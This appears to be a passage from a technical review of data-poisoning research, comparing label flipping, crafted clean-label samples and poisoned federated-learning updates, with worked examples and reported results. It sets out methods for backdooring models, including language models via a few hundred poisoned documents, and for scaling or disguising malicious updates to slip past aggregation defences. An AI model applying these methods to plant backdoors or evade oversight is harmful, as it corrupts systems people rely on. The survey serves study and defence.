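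Other attackers cannot choose their targets. The retailer in the spam-filter example has to target the competitor's email, whether or not it is easy to attack. The average over random targets describes this attacker only if the wanted targets resemble a random draw from the test set. Since the three figures measure different things, the most informative result is the distribution of success rates over targets, from which a reader can work out all three. Defenders can use EPA to find the inputs that need extra protection, such as manual inspection, as Xu and colleagues also recommend.

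### Transformers, language models and image generators

Most of the networks in these experiments are convolutional, meaning their layers apply small filters across the image. Many newer systems are transformers, whose *attention* layers weigh information from all parts of an input against each other. Chen and colleagues tested LeViT-384, which combines both designs, with poisons crafted on the convolutional network VGG11. The targets were unseen views of particular cars, the budget was 1% and the bound was 16. Their attack succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 51% for ordinary gradient matching and 3% for feature collision. Their VGG11 poisons succeeded 80% of the time on ResNet-18. Attention layers therefore didn't stop the attack, but this is only one hybrid network trained on small images.

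Results for purer transformers mostly concern other goals. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) reports that poisoned data also damaged a small vision transformer, but the aim was to lower accuracy on all inputs. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) covers clean-label backdoors with 500 poisoned samples. Against a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, one trigger succeeded 11% of the time when the attacker chose the images to poison at random and 47% when the attacker chose them with a pretrained network. Against a second transformer, trained on traffic signs, the same trigger succeeded about 7% of the time with either method. Across the two networks, choosing images with a pretrained network raised the success rates of two other triggers by 6 to 28 percentage points. Choosing which training samples to alter can therefore matter as much as choosing the target, but it does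 not always.

For large language models, the best evidence on scale again comes from backdoors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor, and that they worked about equally well on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text. As in the image experiments, percentages are misleading here, since assuming a fixed percentage would have greatly overstated how many documents an attacker needs. The result doesn't establish that a constant number of poisons would suffice against a single unaltered target. A backdoor trigger, like the secret prompts of Bouaziz and colleagues, hardly occurs in clean text, so the poisons have little competing evidence to overcome.

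Newer benchmarks also change what counts as success. *PoisonForge* (2026) tests language models trained to follow instructions, and it measures success over many generated texts rather than by the label given to a single target sample. The attacker wants the model to insert a year, animal, place or name into the text it writes for a certain kind of task. This item can be a fixed string, such as "Guatemala", or any member of a category, such as the countries of Central America. For categories, a program checks the output against a word list. The tests vary whether the item should appear once or five times and whether the text should have 100, 500 or 1,000 words. *CBV* (2026) extends clean-label backdoors to models that process images and text together. It assumes the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and knows nothing about the victim's architecture or training.

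Xu and colleagues also tried to teach an image generator the style of a copyrighted picture by training it on a disguised picture. The attack worked for a riverfront scene in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, but failed for a picture in the same style with a much simpler layout. Blurring the picture they used to make the disguise weakened the effect, and with strong blurring the generator learned nothing useful. They did not measure a success rate, but these individual examples suggest that in image generation, too, the outcome depends heavily on which picture the attacker chooses.

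## How does changing only the labels differ from crafting samples?

Someone paid to label pictures can carry out label flipping, such as calling an otter a dog, but can't alter the pictures. Someone who posts pictures on the web can alter every pixel but doesn't choose the labels, and can therefore carry out a clean-label attack. Both kinds of access are realistic. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) points out that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the more than 14 million images of ImageNet, and that such marketplaces are open to almost anyone.

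An annotator who changes only labels needs no optimisation and no knowledge of the network, and a wrong label stays wrong however the victim crops or resizes the picture. But the annotator can only mislabel pictures the victim has already collected, and there may be none that resemble the target sample. Someone who supplies the pictures can make one resemble the target, at least as the network represents it, but it must still look like the labrador it is labelled as. Checking every label stops the annotator but not the crafted pictures, and the reverse is true if the victim takes all the photographs itself.

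### Two factors in one gradient

The difference also appears in what each attacker can do to a training step. A softmax classifier turns its scores into probabilities p that sum to one. Let y be the label written as a list with a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class, and let φ be the picture's feature vector. The picture's gradient with respect to the last-layer weights of class j is then

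(pⱼ − yⱼ) φ.

Flipping a label changes only the label y. With C classes, each picture has C − 1 wrong labels and therefore C − 1 alternative gradients. Crafting a sample keeps y fixed and changes the features φ, which also changes the prediction p because the network computes p from φ.

Suppose there are three classes, in the order dog, otter, beaver, and two features. The target is an otter photograph with features (1, 2). The training set contains another otter photograph with the same features, and the network currently gives it the probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). With the correct label, p − y is (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), so the gradient for the "dog" weights is (0.2, 0.4). Gradient descent subtracts this, which lowers the target's score for "dog". With the label "dog", p − y is (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1) and the gradient for the "dog" weights is (−0.8, −1.6), so subtracting it raises that score.

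The table shows how one training step on a single picture, with a learning rate of 0.1, changes the target's "dog" score relative to its "otter" score. A positive change helps the attacker.

| Training picture | Label | Features | p − y | Change for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otter | Otter | (1, 2) | (0.2, −0.3, 0.1) | −0.25 |
| Otter | Dog (flipped) | (1, 2) | (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1) | +0.75 |
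| Otter | Beaver (flipped) | (1, 2) | (0.2, 0.7, −0.9) | +0.25 |
| Labrador, unaltered | Dog | (2, 1) | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | +0.20 |
| Labrador, crafted halfway | Dog | (1.5, 1.5) | (−0.56, 0.44, 0.12) | +0.45 |
| Labrador, crafted fully | Dog | (1, 2) | (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1) | +0.75 |

A labrador crafted to have the otter's features contributes exactly the same last-layer gradient as an otter relabelled "dog", but a tight perturbation bound may let its features move only halfway to the otter's. Relabelling also removes a correctly labelled otter whose gradient opposed the attack, so the attacker gains 1.00. With the fully crafted labrador, the attacker gains only 0.55, because it replaces a labrador whose gradient already helped slightly.

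Crafting has an advantage over changing labels when no existing picture is suitable. The change in the target's scores is proportional to φ · φₜ, where φ and φₜ are the features of the training picture and the target. For a training picture with features (2, −1), this product is zero, so no label on that picture would move the target's scores in this step. An attacker who can edit the picture can turn its features towards the target's. In the deeper layers, too, the label affects the gradient only through p − y. Flipping a label therefore gives the attacker C − 1 alternative gradients per picture for the whole network, while crafting gives a continuous range within the perturbation bound.

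### Random flips and chosen flips

In the simplest form of label flipping, the attacker picks samples at random and gives each a random wrong label. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* tests this in centralised training on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), with 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each. The table gives the accuracy on clean test images.

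| Images and model | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% |
| Digits, linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% |
| Digits, random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% |
| Clothing, linear support vector machine | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% |
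| Clothing, random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% |

Even with a fifth of the labels wrong, no model lost more than about seven percentage points. The random forest, which combines 100 decision trees, lost less than one. Differences of a point or less mean little because the experiment used a single random seed. None of the models was a neural network. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which deep networks fitted completely random training labels without error and then failed on test data, so a network can learn wrong labels as readily as right ones.

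Random flips do little damage partly because they counteract each other. If 10% of the otters get wrong labels spread evenly over nine other classes, about 1% are labeled as dogs and 90% are still labeled as otters. According to Cinà and colleagues, it was known by 2012 that random flips can be far from the most damaging choice, but finding the most damaging set of labels to flip is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently for large datasets.

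El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, avoid this difficulty by choosing flips for one training step at a time. Their attacker sees the current model and the gradient Δ that honest training would follow. With Δⱼ for the part of Δ that belongs to class j, changing a picture's label from y to c turns the training step away from the honest direction by an amount proportional to

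Δ_c · φ − Δ_y · φ.

The attacker computes this for every picture and wrong label within reach and makes the most harmful changes until the budget runs out. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this is the best choice for a single step when the model is a softmax classifier and the server averages the gradients. It may not be the best over a whole training run.

In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, label flips chosen by the attacker generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random flips, including on a small neural network. For a fixed number of flips, the attacker usually did more damage when choosing from a large pool of samples than from a small one, since a larger pool contains more harmful candidates. But this attacker reads the model's parameters and relabels the data at every step, whereas a paid annotator normally labels a picture once, before training starts.

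### Turning one class into another

An attacker can also keep the flips from cancelling each other out by giving every relabelled sample the same wrong label. In work on label flipping, such as *FedNIA* (2025), "targeted" usually means aimed at a chosen class rather than at one test input.

Such an attack can be hard to notice if the class is rare. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes one against a classifier that recognises vehicles by sound. After the attacker changed 48 training labels (0.5% of the total) from "truck" to "car", the model classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points if the other classes were unaffected. Accuracy did not fall at all, which suggests that the clean model had already misclassified many trucks, or that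 variation between training runs hid the loss.

In federated learning, an attacker can flip labels on the clients they control. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, divided CIFAR-10 evenly and at random among 50 clients. The server picked five clients in each of 200 rounds and averaged their results. Every malicious client relabelled all its dog pictures as cats and otherwise followed the protocol. The researchers mainly measured the *recall* for dogs, the share of dog pictures in the test set that the model labels correctly.

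Without an attack, recall for dogs was about 69%. It didn't change when 2% of the clients were malicious, and it fell by 3 percentage points with 4%, 8 points with 10%, 25 points with 20% and 50 points with 30%. At 40%, the model recognised no dogs, although most of the dogs in the training data still had the right label. Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Since dogs are a tenth of CIFAR-10, the attacker had relabelled 4% of all training pictures. The attack mostly affected dogs and cats. In one set of runs, recall fell by 6.1 points for dogs and rose by 3.0 for cats, while it changed by 0.2 points in total for the other eight classes.

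The number of labels such an attack needs is hard to predict. The 48 truck labels, roughly one truck in six, changed the prediction for nearly all trucks, whereas relabelling one dog in five made the federated model miss only about a third of the dogs it had recognised before. An attacker also could not find the most vulnerable classes by checking which ones a clean model confuses. A clean federated model mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 airplanes for birds, yet relabelling airplanes as birds did more damage than relabelling dogs as cats in most of the settings tested.

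### Late attacks and small shares of clients

The timing of the attack mattered as much as its size. When malicious clients took part only before round 75, the model recovered quickly after they left, and its final recall was about the same as without an attack. When they joined from round 75 onwards, recall swung sharply from round to round, depending on how many malicious clients the server had picked. Late flips have an advantage because honest clients have little time left to train the model back towards the right labels.

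Malicious clients had a particularly large effect in the last round. Averaged over three pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, recall for the attacked class was 12 percentage points lower when at least one malicious client took part in the final round than when none did. For Fashion-MNIST, the difference was 24 points. If five of 50 clients are malicious, a random draw of five includes at least one of them about 42% of the time. An attacker can improve these odds by making their clients available more often than the others, for example by keeping phones plugged in and online.

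Such large shares of malicious clients are unrealistic for some systems. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, note that controlling 25% of the clients of Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, would mean controlling 250 million phones. In their tests, which adjusted the amount of flipped data to the server's aggregation rule, 0.1% malicious clients lowered overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 86.6% to 85.1% under plain averaging. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes a planned exercise in which participants train a shared model on their own drawings. It likewise predicts that a single poisoner will have little effect as long as others contribute honest drawings of the same class. In its simulations with plain averaging, the outcome depended on the share of that class that the attackers relabelled.

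### What would it take to aim flips at one target sample?

Label flipping usually aims at a class or at overall accuracy because natural pictures rarely affect just one test input. To move the otter photograph towards "dog", the attacker should relabel the training pictures whose features have the largest dot product with the target's, which are often the otters most like it. But these pictures also resemble other otters, so the same flips may change the model's predictions for those too. If the attacker flips only a few labels, the remaining otters move the target back towards "otter", and a deep network may just memorise the wrong labels. A crafted poison avoids part of this problem because the attacker can fit its content to the target.

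Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, examined how many labels must change to reverse one particular prediction. They wanted to help people contest automated decisions, but an attacker could ask the same question. Their method extends influence functions from removing training samples to relabelling them:

1. It estimates how much relabelling each training sample would change the predicted probability for the chosen test input.
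2. It sorts the samples by this estimate and adds up the changes, starting with the largest, until the total crosses the decision threshold.
3. It relabels the selected samples and retrains the model to check whether the prediction has really changed.

Yang, Xu and Yu used logistic regression with two classes on five datasets, including film reviews, loan applications and hate speech. The set of samples to relabel was often smaller than 2% of the training data, and finding it took less than a third of a second per test input on a laptop processor. After retraining with the new labels, the prediction changed for 86–87% of test inputs in the hate-speech data, 72–73% in the film reviews and only 39–40% in a set of graded essays. These results contradict their abstract, which states that relabelling fewer than 2% of the samples can always flip a prediction. A small set of flips could sometimes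 reverse even a very confident prediction, so the model's confidence was not always a reliable guide to how easily a prediction could be changed.

These results show that an attacker can target one input by changing only labels, but the conditions favour the attacker, who knows all the training data, and the model's training loss has a single minimum. There are also only two classes, so any change of prediction gives the label the attacker wants. A deep network with ten classes would be harder to attack in all these respects. Jha and colleagues state that an attacker can easily change the prediction for a clean test image by corrupting only labels, but their experiments concern backdoors.

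Those experiments do show how much a careful choice of labels can achieve in a deep network. Their attack, FLIP, first trains a network on ordinary backdoor data, with altered images as well as altered labels, and records its parameters along the way. From a recorded point θₖ, the attacker then compares two training steps. One uses the backdoor data and leads to θₖ₊₁. The other uses only clean images with adjustable labels and leads to θ′ₖ₊₁. The attacker adjusts the labels to minimise

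‖θₖ₊₁ − θ′ₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²,

so that training on clean images imitates training on the backdoor data. During this search, each label is a set of probabilities over all classes. At the end, the attacker flips the labels for which a wrong class has the largest lead over the right one.

Flipping 1,000 labels, 2% of CIFAR-10, made the network give the attacker's label to 99.4% of test images that carried the trigger and lowered its accuracy on clean images by 1.8%. None of the training images contained the trigger. FLIP does with labels roughly what gradient matching does with pixels. The same procedure could in principle start from a network trained on the otter photograph labelled "dog", but Jha and colleagues give no success rate for a single unaltered target.

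The optimised labels also don't have to follow a simple pattern. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) examined 1,500 label flips that FLIP chose to get trucks with a trigger classified as deer. Of these, 1,297 relabelled pictures of trucks and 1,209 assigned the label "deer". A defender who looked only for trucks relabelled as deer would find most of the flips but miss several hundred.

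### Content that misleads an automatic labeller

The distinction between the two attackers no longer holds when software assigns labels based on content, because an attacker who can only submit files may then also be able to influence their labels. In Suciu and colleagues' attack on Android malware detection, a poison failed if the antivirus scanners gave it the wrong label. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately cause such labeling errors in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*.

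Their attack works because antivirus software often looks for specific known patterns, whereas a machine-learning detector depends more on broad properties of the whole file. A small change can therefore reverse the antivirus verdict while leaving the file almost the same to the detector. If a developer uses that verdict as the training label, the detector learns from mislabeled near-copies of the target. This is close to adding the otter photograph to the training set as a "dog", although the attacker never edits a label. It isn't a clean-label attack either, because a competent analyst would not give the altered file that label.

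Yang, Wang and colleagues tested 30 malicious and 30 benign target programs against eight detectors, using labels combined from 13 antivirus products. With 100 poisoned files per target, or 0.06% of the training set, the detectors misclassified the unaltered targets as the attacker intended in 92% of cases on average. With five files per target, the rate was 56%. Performance on other files hardly changed. However, because the experiment attacked all 60 targets at once, using 100 files per target meant that 3.7% of the training set was poisoned.

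The experiment also assumed that the victim would collect the files. Tests on VirusTotal, which scans files with more than 70 antivirus products, supported the attack only for making benign programs look malicious. Altered benign programs went from no detections to about 26 on average. Dataset builders commonly label a file malicious at around ten. Altered malware dropped from 52 detections to about 29, so a developer using the same threshold would normally still have labelled it malicious.

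## How does poisoning the updates work in federated learning?

In federated learning, an attacker who controls a client's software can skip local training and choose the update that the client sends. Suppose a model has one parameter, and the server averages the updates from ten clients, counting each equally. Nine honest clients each send +0.1. The attacker controls the tenth and wants the average to be −0.2, so the ten updates must add up to −2. Since the honest updates add up to +0.9, the attacker sends −2.9.

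To make the average of n clients' updates equal a, the attacker has to send n·a minus the sum of the honest updates. The attacker normally can't see that sum but can ignore it and send n·a, which is −2 here. The average is then −0.11 instead of −0.2, which still moves the model in the wrong direction. Multiplying an update by n, called *scaling* or *boosting*, cancels the server's division by n.

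A server can defend against this attack by capping the size of each update. With a cap of 0.5, the server shrinks the attacker's update from −2.9 to −0.5, and the average becomes (0.9 − 0.5)/10 = +0.04. The attacker still slows the model's training but can't reverse its direction.

### Four aggregation rules

The cap is an example of *norm bounding*. A real update Δ is a vector of many numbers, and its norm ‖Δ‖ is the vector's magnitude. If the norm exceeds a threshold τ, the server multiplies the update by τ/‖Δ‖, which shrinks it but keeps its direction. The server then averages all the updates as usual.

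The *trimmed mean* treats each parameter separately. If the server expects up to m malicious clients, it sorts the values it received for a parameter, discards the m largest and the m smallest, and averages the rest.

*Krum* compares whole updates. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, and it keeps only the update with the lowest total. In the example with m = 1, each honest update has a total of 0, while −2.9 has a total of 7 × 3² = 63. *Multi-Krum* sets the chosen update aside and applies Krum again to the rest until it has chosen c updates, which it then averages. It requires n − c > 2m + 2, so c can be at most five with the ten updates here.

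| Aggregation rule | What the server does with the ten updates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all of them | −0.2 |
| Norm bounding, τ = 0.5 | Shortens −2.9 to −0.5, then averages | +0.04 |
| Trimmed mean, m = 1 | Discards −2.9 and one +0.1, then averages | +0.1 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 1 | Averages five updates that are close together | +0.1 |

The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum remove the attack completely here because the honest clients send identical updates. In practice, their data differ, so their updates do too, and a false update can resemble an honest one. The server also has to guess m. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared such rules in 2021 and noted that real applications used only the plain mean.

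### A sandal that should pass for a sneaker

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues used scaling against a single target sample in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. They randomly divided Fashion-MNIST's 60,000 training images among ten clients, one of them malicious, and all ten took part in every round. The target sample was a picture of a sandal, and the poison class was "sneaker". In each round, the malicious client started from the current global model, trained it briefly on the sandal labelled "sneaker", and multiplied the resulting change by ten.

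The global model's confidence in "sneaker" was 63% in round 2, 93% in round 3 and 99% in round 4, and the model still became accurate on other images. The attack worked faster, reaching 82% confidence in round 2, when the attacker assumed that the honest clients' combined update would match the previous round's and corrected for it.

A server that inspects individual updates could notice this attack, because the malicious update on its own produces a model with much lower accuracy and its distances from the other updates are unusual. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore added two terms to the attacker's loss: the ordinary training loss on the client's correctly labelled data, and the malicious update's distance from the honest clients' average update in the previous round. The attacker scales only the part of the update that concerns the sandal. In 10 of 15 rounds, this version passed an accuracy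 check with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.

Another version of the attack alternated between the two aims, taking ten steps towards looking normal for each scaled step towards the wrong label. It passed both kinds of check in almost every round but took longer to work. The model's confidence in "sneaker" was only 17% in round 2 and reached 88% in round 4.

The attack also worked against two aggregation rules designed to resist malicious updates. Krum uses one client's update without averaging, so the attacker needed to scale its update by a factor of only 2, and the server selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter. Under this rule, an unscaled malicious update made the model label the sandal a "sneaker" with a confidence close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds.

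Bhagoji and colleagues then tested whether poisoned data could achieve the same result. They added up to 1,000 copies of the sandal labelled "sneaker" to the malicious client's roughly 6,000 images and had the client follow the protocol. The global model's prediction for the sandal didn't change. Scaling up the resulting update made the global model worse, because it also magnified everything the client had learned from its other images.

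The experiment shows a large difference between the two methods, but under conditions that favour the attacker. The malicious client was one of only ten and took part in every round. The main results also concern a single target sample, a sandal, so they don't measure the attack's success rate over many targets.

### Replacing the whole model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, needed only one malicious client in one round. Their aim was a backdoor that responds to natural features, such as the green cars that a model should label as birds. The attacker trains a complete model θ* that performs well on ordinary inputs and also contains the backdoor, then tries to make the server adopt it. In their version of federated learning, the server computes

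θ ← θ + (η/n) Σ Δᵢ,

where n is the total number of clients, including those not taking part in the round, and η is now the server's learning rate. The attacker sends the update

(n/η)(θ* − θ).

The server multiplies this update by η/n and adds it to θ, which gives θ* plus the honest clients' contributions. Late in training, the honest updates mostly cancel out, so this attack, called *model replacement*, leaves the new global model close to θ*.

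The attacker scaled its update by a factor of 100 in both main experiments. In the first, 100 clients held unequal shares of CIFAR-10 and the server picked ten per round. The backdoors targeted green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of striped walls. In the second, a model trained on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users to predict the next word, with 100 users per round. The attacker wanted it to complete a given phrase with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

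A single malicious update immediately raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task. Poisoned data alone had no such effect when the attacker took part only once. However, the image test for each backdoor used only three held-back photographs, from which Bagdasaryan and colleagues made 1,000 rotated and cropped versions.

They also tested different shares of malicious clients over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well with model replacement as one with 20% by poisoning data. In the word-prediction task, 0.01% of the users, or about eight people, were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. For a similar effect with poisoned data, the results section gives 2.5% of the users, which would be about 2,000, but the introduction gives 400.

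The backdoor fades as honest clients continue training. If the attacker inserts it early in training, when updates are large, they soon overwrite it, but a backdoor inserted near the end can last a long time. How long it lasts also depends on what the backdoor makes the model do. One that made the model complete "like driving" with "Jeep" worked for little more than 20 rounds, perhaps because honest users often write the same phrase with other endings.

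The two research groups criticised each other's methods. Bhagoji and colleagues wrote that model replacement is ineffective before the global model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues later objected that the sandal attack fails on large networks and requires the malicious client to take part in every round, because its boosted training makes the model forget. The sandal attack therefore suits an attacker whose client is always present, while model replacement suits one who gets a single chance late in training. That chance can come after release, since many federated systems keep training then.

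An attacker can also adapt model replacement to avoid detection. They can scale the update by a smaller factor, which still gives high backdoor accuracy, or add a penalty to the training loss for whatever the server treats as abnormal. If the server uses secure aggregation, it can't inspect individual updates. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) described model replacement as highly effective but less realistic than ordinary backdoor training on clients, because it assumes a stronger attacker.

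### Staying within the spread of honest updates

Scaled updates tend to be outliers, and the trimmed mean and Krum are designed to remove outliers. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that an attacker with several clients can do without them. The attacker first runs honest training on those clients and uses their updates to estimate the mean μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ of the honest values for every parameter j. All the malicious clients then send the same update,

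μⱼ + zσⱼ for every j,

where z sets the size of the shift.

Suppose honest clients' values for one parameter average +0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacker who wants to lower it by 1.5 standard deviations sends +0.025. About one honest client in 15 would send an even lower value, so the attacker's value doesn't look suspicious. The damage builds up because the malicious clients all push in the same direction as each other, for every parameter and in every round, while honest clients' deviations partly cancel out.

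The attacker chooses z to give the largest shift that still leaves enough honest clients with more extreme values. In Baruch and colleagues' example, 24 of 50 clients are malicious. The malicious clients need two honest clients with more extreme values to form a majority of 26 and determine the median. Baruch and colleagues calculate 48/50 = 0.96 and set z = 1.75, the point below which 96% of a normal distribution lies. But only 26 clients are honest, so on average only one of them would lie beyond that point. Using 24/26 instead gives a z of about 1.43.

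Krum is instead vulnerable because honest updates are far apart when a model has many parameters, since each update deviates from the mean in many of them. If the deviations are independent, a false update with z = 1 is no further from an honest update than two honest updates are from each other. The malicious clients also send identical updates, which lowers their Krum totals because the distance between the copies is zero.

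Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on small networks with 51 clients whose data came from the same distribution. Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 model reached an accuracy of 59.6%. With 20% of the clients malicious and z = 1, accuracy fell by 28% of that value under the plain mean, 45% under the trimmed mean, 66% under Krum and 52% under Bulyan, which applies Krum and then a trimmed mean. Their formula gives a maximum z of only about 0.5 for this share of clients, so the attack worked even outside the range meant to keep it hidden.

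The plain mean did best because it dilutes small shifts. If 24% of clients shift a parameter by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.36 standard deviations. But the mean offers no protection against a single scaled update. An attacker who doesn't know the server's rule can have one client send a scaled update and the others send small shifts.

Most of these tests were untargeted, but one targeted a single image. The attacker controlled 12 of the 51 clients and trained a model to give that image a wrong label while keeping every parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the estimated mean. The global model gave the image the wrong label more than 95% of the time under every rule. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 59.6% to 58.4% under the mean, 57.9% under the trimmed mean and about 54% under Krum and Bulyan. This attack is similar to the targeted attack on the otter, but the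 target images came from the training set and almost a quarter of the clients were malicious.

### A crafted poison on one client

An attacker could also place crafted poisons, such as the altered labradors, on a client that otherwise behaves honestly. Suppose 100 clients each hold 500 random CIFAR-10 images, about 50 of them dogs. An attacker who alters every dog picture on one client poisons 10% of that client's data but only 0.1% of all training data. Most of the CIFAR-10 experiments with gradient matching poisoned 1% of the training data, which here would mean altering every dog picture on ten clients.

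The poisons also act at irregular intervals, because the client takes part in one round in ten on average. In that round its update has a weight of one tenth, so the poisons make up 1% of the data that the chosen clients use. In the other rounds, honest clients train the model on clean data. Tolpegin and colleagues found that a federated model recovered quickly from flipped labels once the malicious clients had left, and a model would probably recover from crafted samples in the same way. When the clients are phones, the gaps between a client's rounds are much longer, and the client may never take part again.

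Local training can also weaken the attack. Gradient matching crafts poisons whose gradient matches that of the mislabelled target at one set of parameters. In federated averaging, the client takes many steps before sending an update, and its model may fit the poisons during those steps. Their gradients then shrink, and the remaining steps contribute little to the attack.

The global model also changes between when the attacker crafts the poisons and when the server picks the client. This may matter less than the dilution, since gradient matching already works on centralised networks that change throughout training. Gradient matching needs only a surrogate model, although Bhagoji and colleagues exclude clean-label attacks from their comparison partly on the grounds that these require the global parameters and the attacker lacks them. The server sends the current parameters to every client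 it picks, so the attacker could craft new poisons each time. But anyone able to read the parameters on a device can probably change its update too, and then has little reason to craft poisons.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider clean-label poisoning irrelevant when the clients are phones, because no one inspects the data on them. They think it could matter when the clients are companies or hospitals that check the data they collect from customers or patients, but they left this case to future work. A patient may be able to influence an image but not its diagnosis, much like someone who posts altered photos of labradors on the web but doesn't control how they are labeled.

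In the sandal experiment, 1,000 mislabelled copies of the target sample on one client in ten had no effect. A perfect crafted poison would contribute the same gradient as one such copy, so a few crafted samples under a tight perturbation bound would be unlikely to do better in the same setting. They might succeed if they reached many clients, or if clean models classified the target sample inconsistently.

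Recent attacks on federated learning that alter features or optimise labels address other problems. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) changes selected features of benign samples to values typical of extreme malicious ones and keeps the label "benign". It measures success on malicious test samples edited in the same way, which makes it a backdoor attack. *PoiCGAN* (2026) changes features and labels together. It states that clean-label attacks typically don't achieve high success rates because their features aren't distinct enough for the model to learn.

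*Partner in Crime* (2024) changes only labels, but chooses them with a surrogate model. The attacker finds classes whose samples produce updates similar to those of the class under attack, and gives these samples *soft labels*, which spread the probability over several classes. The paper reports stronger targeted attacks under Krum, the median and a newer defence called Flame. All three attacks either change labels or edit the test input, so they don't show how often crafted clean-label samples on a client would change the prediction for one unaltered photograph. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites evidence that aggregation can dilute even mislabelled data enough to make the attack largely ineffective.

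### What happens with few malicious clients?

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared poisoned data with poisoned updates, using shares of malicious clients they consider realistic for systems with thousands to billions of devices. All their attacks are untargeted. They argue that only two kinds of attacker are plausible. The first changes the data on up to about 0.1% of the clients once, before training, and never sees the model. The second has broken into up to about 0.01% of the clients, reads the global model whenever the server picks one of them, and sends a newly computed false update each time.

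The tenfold difference reflects the difficulty of breaking into devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker who buys phones would pay about $25 for each and would still have to disable its built-in protections. In a system with a billion users, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often, and a way to avoid detection by security software. People with such access could earn more from stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware.

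In the data attack, the malicious clients flip labels and make noisy copies of the flipped samples so that there are more of them. In the update attack, they train the model to do worse on correct data. If the server uses the plain mean, they then multiply the resulting update by a very large factor, such as 10²⁰. The table gives the model's accuracy under the plain mean.

| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoned on 0.1% of clients | Updates poisoned on 0.01% of clients |
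|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Taken at face value, the figures show that false updates did more damage than poisoned data on all three datasets, with a tenth as many clients. On FEMNIST, false updates from about three clients lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points, while poisoned data on 34 clients lowered it by 2.

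The figures are not entirely consistent, however. The results section gives a loss of about 5 points for poisoned data on FEMNIST and about 2 for poisoned updates, which reverses the order. For Purchase, the accuracy without an attack is 85.4% in one place and 81.2% in another. 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, and 0.01% of 5,000 is half a client. The paper doesn't explain how the experiments represented these fractions.

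Shejwalkar and colleagues also measured accuracy in a way that favours the server. They recorded the model's highest accuracy in any round, so a model that an attacker ruins late in training still scores well. If three of 34,000 clients are malicious and the server picks 50 in each of 500 rounds, it has about an 89% chance of picking at least one of the three. That client could then destroy the model by multiplying its update by 10²⁰. A real server would achieve the recorded accuracy only if it kept earlier versions of the model and returned to the best one.

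The data attack used more poisoned samples than most phones would permit. Each malicious client had 20,000 to 50,000 of them, while an honest CIFAR-10 client had about 50 samples in total. When Shejwalkar and colleagues limited malicious clients to 100 times the average amount of data, the attack caused negligible accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST under plain averaging, even with 1% of the clients malicious.

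With norm bounding, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, neither kind of attack lowered accuracy by more than about one point at the shares of compromised clients considered realistic. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, in which 0.1% of clients sent false updates, the attack did not affect the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum models, and it lowered accuracy under norm bounding by less than 5%. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that federated learning is highly robust in practice and that simple defences are enough.

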